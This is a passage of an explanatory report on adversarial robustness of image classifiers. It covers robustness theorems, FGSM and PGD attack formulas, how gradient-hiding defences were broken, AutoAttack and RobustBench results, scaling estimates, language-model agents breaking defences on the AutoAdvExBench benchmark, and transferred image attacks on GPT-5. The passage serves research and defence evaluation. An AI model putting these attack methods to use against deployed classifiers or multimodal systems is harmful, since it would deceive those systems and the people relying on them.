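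Pal and colleagues' positive theorem differs from Dai and Gifford's negative one in its assumption about how to weight images. Dai and Gifford weight all possible images equally, while Pal and colleagues weight each image by how often it occurs in the data. A safety case is about inputs that occur in use and small changes to them, so Pal and colleagues' weighting is the relevant one.

It is uncertain whether real photographs meet Pal and colleagues' conditions. They argue that natural images are probably concentrated, because people recognise them robustly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that the impossibility theorems do not apply to concentrated data, but that a robust classifier may still not exist because the classes may be too close together. Nobody can measure the volume of the region that all photographs of cats occupy, or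 how close that region is to the one for dogs.

Some negative results do not depend on how the data are distributed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof does not apply to networks in use, because training changes their weights.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

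A robust classifier may also have to give up some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which this is unavoidable. The class y is +1 or −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and k weak features, each equal to ηy plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = 3/√k.

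With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and the sign of each one matches the class only about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can move this mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the reliable feature between +1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

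Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the clean accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the reliable one. The attack makes an input of class +1 with a correct reliable feature look exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with an incorrect one. Suppose a classifier's clean accuracy is 99%. The reliable feature is incorrect on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those. On the rest it must follow the weak features rather than the reliable one, so it misclassifies the attacked inputs that look like them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. In general, if the reliable feature is correct with probability p, a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p).

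More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. In the earlier example of vertical and horizontal lines, by contrast, the weakness came from using a linear classifier. Fawzi and colleagues show that for 2 by 2 images, a classifier based on products of pairs of pixels classifies every image correctly and has an L2 robustness of about 0.71. A linear classifier with perfect accuracy can reach at most 0.1 when the brightness difference a is 0.05.

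Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image classification differs from the Tsipras task. If every two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust at radius r by choosing the class that contains the nearest point. This works because a change of at most r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least 2r − r = r from every other. The Tsipras task does not meet this condition, because its reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features of the two classes overlap.

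To see whether real images meet it, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels:

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.005 |

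The SVHN figures exclude three faulty examples, and Restricted ImageNet also contained a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, half the distance is greater than the attack limit, so a classifier could be perfectly robust on these particular images.

This is weaker evidence about new images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. An L-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of 3,072 values differs by that much, as could easily happen between two photographs of the same cat. Even with random labels, the classes in the training set would be well separated unless near-duplicates happened to get different labels. The measurement refutes the idea that existing test sets force a trade-off, but it does not establish that the classes are separated among real-world images in general.

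Even where a robust classifier exists, training may fail to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes tasks in which the data suffice to identify a robust classifier and ordinary training is fast, but no efficient algorithm that learns from statistical averages of the data can find a robust one. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) discusses Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that, under an isoperimetric assumption about the data, a model with only about as many parameters (adjustable values) as training examples cannot fit noisy data closely unless its output changes steeply with the input. In practice, the difficulty appears on new images. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, one adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation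 as the problem and stresses the amount of training data.

### Why random noise misses the weakness

Random noise generally has to be much larger than an attack to change a linear classifier's decision, because noise spreads over every dimension while an attack moves straight towards the boundary. The gap grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so noise has to be about 55 times as large as the smallest attack before it has a fair chance of crossing a flat boundary.

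Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how rarely smaller noise succeeds. If a flat boundary lies at L2 distance ε from an input with D values, and a tester picks a random point within a larger distance ρ, the chance that the point is across the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/ρ²)^(D/2).

For D = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as large as the attack, this is about one in ten million.

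They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, an attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images they tried 2,000 random changes, limited in size to a given multiple of the smallest successful attack they had found. Random changes fooled the network on 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the size of that attack, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. The formula for a flat boundary predicts at most about 0.02% at ten times. Either the boundaries near many of these images are curved, or the attack missed shorter routes across them. Random changes thus detect vulnerable images better than the flat model predicts, but they missed most of them even at ten times the size.

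If noise causes errors, attacks are likely to be easy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the isoperimetric inequality for normally distributed noise to bound the distance to the nearest error. If noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes an error 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error, even though the noise has typically moved a CIFAR-10 image by 55σ. At one error per million noisy images, the distance is still at most 4.75σ. A classifier can therefore pass a test on a million noisy copies without a failure and still be vulnerable to an attack much smaller than the noise. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) finds a similar link between rare errors and nearby attacks in a task with two concentric spheres. It concludes that defence is possible but would require classifiers that make fewer errors to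 begin with.

### How much of the space a network assigns to a class

A more recent explanation for small attacks concerns the regions that networks assign to their classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs to which a network gives a certain class with a probability above 0.9. They sample this region by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability until it passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

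(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one axis and D if it is equal along all of them.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

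A region that extends in nearly every direction should be close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise for a region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared L2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. In each of them, the squared difference between the point and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6. The second term is the square of the distance by which the point lies beyond the ellipsoid in the other d directions.

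With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is a squared distance of about 509, or a distance of 22.6. With d = 3,060, the first term is only 2. In simulations with large ellipsoids, the total squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. That is still a distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value allows an L2 change of at most 1.7, so the model explains why the distance falls as dimension rises but not why such small attacks succeed.

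Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. The networks' robust accuracies ranged from 0% to above 70%. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had and the farther they lay from random points. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

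This correlation does not prove that high-dimensional regions cause vulnerability. Adversarial training could raise robust accuracy and shrink the regions without either effect causing the other. The sampling method also links the two measurements. In a fragile network, a tiny adjustment is enough to make noise register confidently as a cat, so the samples stay close to their random starting points and spread over almost as many dimensions as the noise. A high ratio may therefore partly be another measure of how easy the network is to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found much the same ratio when they sampled images using CLIP, a network that matches images with text, for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

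The 0.9 threshold complicates the comparison between networks. Standard networks often give correctly classified photographs a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust networks usually give them 0.6 to 0.7, so the region above 0.9 excludes most of the photographs that a robust network gets right. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because people recognise cats in drawings and through static as well as in photographs. The images that a person would confidently call a cat therefore spread over many more dimensions than the photographs in a dataset.

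None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its regions. A direct test would be to train a network for this without using adversarial examples, then check whether its robust accuracy rises.

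## Attack experiments with small changes

The theorems do not establish whether a particular network misclassifies images close to real photographs. Researchers test this by searching the norm ball around each test image for an image that the network misclassifies. They have repeatedly concluded that a network was robust when their search was too weak to find its failures.

### One step along the gradient

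An attacker needs a measure of how close the network is to a mistake, usually the cross-entropy loss, L(f(x), y). This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network f gives to the true class y. The loss is almost 0 when the network is confident and right, and 2.3 when it gives the true class a probability of 10%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the image, much as developers use gradients to adjust the weights in training.

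The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

The attack moves every input value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. On the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, it flips the decision once ε passes 0.05, and no other L-infinity attack can flip it with a smaller ε.

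A network's scores are not linear, so a full step can overshoot. Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ, in units of 1/255, gives a score margin of (δ − 3)² − 2. The margin on the original image is 7, and the gradient there is negative, so raising the value slightly reduces the margin. With ε = 8, a single full step gives δ = 8, where the margin is 23 and the decision is further from flipping than before. A step of 2 would have reduced the margin to −1 and flipped the decision.

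### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y))).

Here δₜ is the change to the image after t steps and α is the step size. The attack runs as follows:

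1. Choose a random change δ₀ inside the norm ball.
2. Calculate the gradient at the altered image x + δ₀.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Under an L-infinity limit, this means cutting back any value that has moved by more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255. The steps add up to 20/255, so a pixel value can cross the full 16/255 width of the ε-ball. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) gives the formula for an earlier version of the iterated attack and mostly uses steps of 0.15ε, twenty of which add up to 3ε.

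PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the ball. Testers therefore often run it several times from different random starts. Some also replace the cross-entropy loss with the highest score of any wrong class minus the true class's score.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Madry and colleagues framed it in 2017 as a problem with two nested parts:

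minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner part finds the most damaging allowed change for each training image. The outer part looks for weights θ that make the resulting loss small on average, where E is the average over images and their labels. Ordinary training omits the inner part and minimises the loss on the unaltered images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images, calculates the loss on the altered images and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the next batch, the developer runs PGD again on the updated network.

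If the inner search always found the true maximum, a low training loss would show that the decisions on the training images were robust. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss shows resistance to that version of PGD. An independent test needs stronger attacks and new images.

A widely used variant called TRADES calculates the loss on the original image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Developers can trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy by adjusting the weight on the penalty.

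The attack adds a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of classifying an image once. Ordinary training takes about three per image. Their version of TRADES takes 27: 20 for the ten attack steps, one for the original image's scores, and six to calculate the loss and update the weights. Each training iteration therefore takes about nine times as much computation.

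### Defences that hid the gradient

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences into three groups: those that train the network on adversarial examples, those that use a second classifier to detect and reject altered images, and those that "purify" the input by trying to remove the perturbation before classification. The paper counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

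Defences often failed because they made the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary away from the images. For example, a network with two classes and a score margin of 5 gives the true class a probability of 99.3%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, the margin becomes 500 and the probability of the other class falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged. The network appears to resist attack, but it classifies every image as it did before, so every adversarial example for the old network still works.

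Defensive distillation, published in 2015, had much the same effect. It divided a network's scores by a large constant during training and removed the division afterwards, which left the final scores very large. Carlini and Wagner broke it by attacking the scores instead of the probabilities (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*).

Other defences hid the gradient with operations that have no useful derivative. Rounding pixel values, for example, produces a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can apply the rounding when classifying the image but ignore it when calculating the gradient. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such techniques in 2018 against defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and, according to Talluri, broke seven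 of them.

Later papers broke thirteen defences in 2020 and nine in 2022. Diffusion-based purification then looked promising. It adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The removal involves a long chain of random steps, which makes the gradient hard to calculate. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradient calculation in 2025 and sampled the randomness properly, after which the defence failed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

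Adversarial training has held up better, but according to Talluri, Li and colleagues showed that TRADES can also hide gradients under some combinations of batch size, penalty weight and learning rate. One warning sign of hidden gradients is a gradient-free (black-box) attack that beats a gradient-based (white-box) one. The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more, so a worse result suggests a poor search.

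### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It combines four attacks that need no tuning by the tester:

- The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
- The second is the same search on a different loss, the score margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick in the example above no longer works.
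- FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the alterations that bring the network closer to a mistake.

In AutoAttack, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that they obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench.

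Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a network's true robust accuracy is 60%, 40% of the test images are either already misclassified or have a harmful change in the ball. If an attack finds failures on only three-quarters of those images, the published figure will be 70%, and the result won't show that this is ten points too high. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that found more failures than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

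An attack's effectiveness also depends on how it is programmed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack by how closely it approached the best result of any attack across all perturbation sizes, with 100% as a perfect match. The self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute the difference to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the second library could unknowingly overstate a classifier's robust accuracy.

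Attack results occasionally show that a search missed changes that would have fooled the network. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet network while limiting the total of all changes to pixel values. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of the images. When they also limited each value's change to 4/255, it succeeded on 67.25%. The extra restriction can't make the network more vulnerable, since every change it allows was already allowed. The first search must therefore have missed successful attacks on at least 3.75% of the images.

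### Where robust accuracy stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives the gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy | Mean gap to ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 75.28 | 7.59 |
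| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 87.28 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 44.78 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 62.12 | 8.52 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The last column compares the clean accuracy of each robust model with that of an ordinary model of the same or a related architecture.

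The leading network on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, by Amini and colleagues, has 93.6% clean accuracy, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 18.3% of the test images. An attacker who can alter every pixel by up to 8/255 therefore succeeds on about one in five of the images that the network originally classifies correctly. An ordinary network with similar clean accuracy fails on all such images, so adversarial training greatly improves robustness. The error rate is still far above the one misread sign in ten million that the earlier safety calculation allowed, although that limit applied to all signs a car meets and this rate applies only to attacked images.

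The record has risen slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it from 71.07% to 73.71% in 2024, and Amini and colleagues then reached 75.28%. None of the 98 models in that ranking is newer than 2024, although Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report accuracy for four robust ImageNet networks on the same random sample of 1,000 images. The best, a transformer network, Swin-L, has 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. At this sample size, the 95% margin of error on the AutoAttack figure is about three percentage points either way. ResNet-101, a smaller, convolutional network, has 71.0% accuracy on clean images and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

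With 100 steps of PGD alone, Swin-L scored 63.9%, 1.6 points above its AutoAttack result, and ResNet-101 scored 46.5%, 4.3 points above its own. PGD is a fairly good test of these networks, which suggests that their gradients are informative, but it overstates the robustness of the weakest one most.

The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the figures do not show that classifiers are almost as robust on large photographs as on small ones.

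### The accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy an ordinary model would have reached. Bunzel calculated the loss of clean accuracy for each robust model in several ways. Compared with the best ordinary model on each dataset, the mean loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. This comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effect of using an older or smaller network. Matching the architectures removes much of the network effect, and the mean loss then ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

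About half of the matches are approximate. Where Bunzel found no published figure for an architecture, the comparison uses a related one, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The 90 direct matches alone give a range of 4.0 to 14.0 points. The comparison may also understate the drop in accuracy, because developers trained many of the leading robust models, but not the ordinary ones, on millions of additional synthetic images.

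The mean includes many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the L-infinity limit have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. On average, they misclassify about one image in 16, nearly thirteen times the best ordinary model's rate of one in 200.

If a system is rarely attacked, the robust model's extra errors on unattacked images could easily outweigh its benefit. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and the robust model fails on 24.7% of them, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. Few uses outside security come close to that rate. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, so a system that faces rare but catastrophic attacks needs a different calculation.

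These gaps do not settle the theoretical dispute over whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that some tasks force this trade-off, while Yang and colleagues argued that image classification need not. Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy with present training methods, which may not be the smallest possible. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can partly avoid the trade-off. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of this kind, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, at 4.27 points.

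### Would larger models solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy is low merely because researchers have used too little computing power. They trained WideResNet networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the results. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

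loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on original and attacked images. Larger networks reduce the first term, more data reduces the second, and neither reduces the constant 0.48.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the computation required at 7,822 × N × D operations, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation.

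The constant sets the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy under a PGD attack with a straight line fitted to their experiments:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Imperfect synthetic images raise the constant. With the best image generator in the study, it is about 0.56, which corresponds to an accuracy plateau of about 84%.

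They estimate human accuracy on the attacked images at roughly 90% too, because some of the attacks make an image look like another class to people. A network would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach that level even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, used a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

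The estimate of 10³⁰ is fragile because, close to a plateau, a small change in the target or the constant greatly changes the computing power required. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula, which gave a constant of 0.52. The same conversion puts that plateau at about 87%, below the human level, so under this formula no amount of computing power would reach the human level. The broader finding, that scaling up existing methods brings small and shrinking gains, depends much less on the choice of formula.

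Better methods could change the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to help choose a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% robust accuracy and beat a 267-million-parameter predecessor trained with the same computing budget. Amini and colleagues added a technique called MeanSparse to the WideResNet-94-16 architecture of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and the resulting network resists attacks on an additional 1.57% of the test images.

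### Robustness under one norm and another

A network trained against one kind of small change may remain weak against others. Robustness to one kind guarantees only a little robustness to another. The L2 size of a change is never smaller than its largest single component, so a decision that is constant throughout an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is also constant throughout the L2 ball of that radius. But that radius is only about 0.031, well below the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Conversely, a decision that is constant throughout an L2 ball of radius 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255.

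The mismatch between training and attack is most severe when the attacker may alter a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks against changes to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in an image. Networks trained against L-infinity or L2 changes fell below 10% robust accuracy under the strongest attacks, while one trained against changes to a few pixels kept about 32%.

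These attacks can be very large in the norms that the first two networks were trained for. Changing all three colour values of 20 pixels from black to white gives an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of about 7.7. The networks' training was not meant to protect against changes this large. The results show that a robust accuracy of 75% under one norm is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who ignores that norm, such as someone who sticks a small mark on an object.

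Shirian and colleagues examined attacks under the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes. Such attacks tend to concentrate on a few values, but on ordinary networks they worked almost as well when the attacker had to spread the change out. In 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success when the change to each value was capped, with caps ranging from 2/255 to 32/255. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%, and the change spread over nearly three times as many values.

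This fits the earlier description of ordinary networks as vulnerable in very many directions at once. Adversarially trained networks varied more, and some attacks on them depended heavily on large changes to individual values. The attacker also has to plan for the cap, because trimming a finished attack to fit it lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with searching under the cap from the start.

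A broader test by Dai and colleagues covered 16 models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model. This is possible because the attacker steers the network towards a wrong answer instead of leaving it with no information. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robust accuracy across several kinds of change was 23.5 points below the average, so an average over attacks can hide the weakness that an attacker would use.

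### Language-model agents as attackers

Breaking an unusual defence used to require a specialist who could read its code, find where it hid the gradient and write a custom attack. Carlini, Rando and their colleagues created the AutoAdvExBench benchmark to test whether language-model agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler ones from a teaching course. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and may use any method of attack. The defence counts as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

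The agents worked through four stages: running the defended network, making it differentiable to provide gradients, applying FGSM, and extending FGSM to an iterated attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best single model on published defences in the first version of the paper. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

Hidden gradients were a major obstacle, as they had been for human researchers. In one case, the agent replaced a difficult operation's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is unrelated to the class. Old software was another obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

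The latest scores come from the 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*:

| Agent | Teaching defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at breaking the teaching defences, but it broke more than twice as many of the published ones. Success on tidy exercises therefore did not reliably predict success on real research code. Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since 2025, so 37% is better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

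A successful attack on the benchmark does not always discredit the original defence, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified versions. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works. The first version of the paper reported that an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so there is little reason to trust a defence merely because nobody has attacked it yet.

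### Small changes and large multimodal models

Large multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, answer questions about images in words. They act as classifiers when the question has a fixed list of possible answers. An outside attacker cannot calculate the gradients of a closed model like GPT-5, but can use the gradients of open models to alter an image and hope that it also fools the closed one. Such attacks often try to make the altered image resemble a chosen target picture in the internal representations of several open models.

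These transferred attacks still worked on GPT-5 in early 2026. Wizwand's *Black-box Adversarial Attack on GPT-5*, a public table of benchmark results, lists success rates of 100% for a method called M-Attack-V2, 98% for its predecessor M-Attack and 94% for FOA-Attack. M-Attack-V2 scored lower on measures of how many of the target picture's keywords appeared in the model's answer, with 92% on the loosest measure and 30% on the strictest. GPT-5 therefore usually described something like the target without matching every detail.

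The other six methods in the table have success rates between 1% and 8%. A developer who had tested GPT-5 with only those methods would have concluded that it resisted at least 92% of attacks. The table omits the size limit on the changes, so its figures cannot be compared with those from RobustBench. It also measures how a model describes an image, which is a looser test than whether a decision between fixed classes changes. The same attacks may do better or worse on GPT-5's successors.

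## Experiments with larger changes that keep the class

Most attack experiments change each pixel by at most a few brightness levels, so testers can assume that the true class stays the same. Rotation, fog or rewording can change almost every value in the input. Testers then need another reason to believe that the true class is unchanged before they count a different decision as an error.

### What keeps the class the same

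That reason depends on how the tester makes the change.

| Kind of change | Why the class should survive | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (rotation, shift, viewpoint) | The object stays the same | A 6 becomes a 9, or the object leaves the frame |
| Photometric and weather (blur, brightness, fog) | Only the light, air or camera differs | Too little of the object remains visible |
| Edit by a generative model | The instruction leaves the defining features alone | The model changes more than the instruction asked for |
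| Paraphrase of a text | The meaning stays the same | A negation, a threat or a degree of certainty gets lost |
| Rewrite of a program | The program still does the same thing | The class depends on more than the program's output |

Rotating or shifting an image leaves empty corners or edges that software has to fill. The fill, rather than the rotation or shift, may then change the classifier's output. A new viewpoint is harder to produce because it shows surfaces that were not visible in the original photograph.

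Fog can hide the class without changing the object. A simple model of fog replaces each brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with tx + (1 − t)a, where a is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. This multiplies contrast by t. If the letters on a stop sign differ from their background by 0.2, they differ by 0.02 when t is 0.1, which is about five of the 255 steps in an eight-bit image. When t is 0.01, the difference is about half a step and the letters may vanish. The object is still a stop sign, but nobody could read it from the image, so a classifier should decline to answer.

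Paraphrases have the weakest guarantee of keeping the class, because only a reader can judge whether two sentences mean the same. "The scan shows no clear sign of a tumour" and "The scan clearly shows no sign of a tumour" share nearly all their words, but only the first might call for another scan. Testers can use a language model to check paraphrases, but if a similar model wrote them, the two may make the same mistakes.

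Program rewrites can have the strongest guarantee of keeping the class. Renaming a variable, swapping two independent steps or adding code that never runs usually doesn't change a program's results, and someone disguising malware can combine hundreds of such rewrites. But renaming a function breaks a program that looks the function up by name while running. Some classes also depend on more than a program's results. Two password checks may accept the same passwords, but if one stops at the first wrong character, its timing reveals how much of a guess was right. A classifier that looks for security flaws should treat the two checks differently.

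### Rotations and standard corruptions

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* reported some of the first experiments on geometric changes. Combinations of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, chosen to cause errors, cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from above 90% to below 10%. Random changes from the same range lowered it far less.

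An attacker who rotates and shifts an image has only three numbers to choose, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, and can try nearly every combination. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions of an image. The search uses no gradients, so hiding them is no defence against it. It can miss a failure between two tested angles, and only a certificate can rule out such failures.

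Developers often add altered copies of images to the training data, a technique called data augmentation. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) warns that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not protect against larger ones. He also describes how classifiers rely on backgrounds and so may classify a fish on grass as a rabbit.

The standard benchmark for blur, noise and weather is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 19 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and a later set added ten more types. Every classifier receives the same corrupted images, so the benchmark measures average performance and does not search for the corruptions that a particular network handles worst. Developers can also train on the benchmark's corruptions, but Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues note in *Disentangling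 Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that this can lead to overfitting to particular types.

### Requirements in plain language

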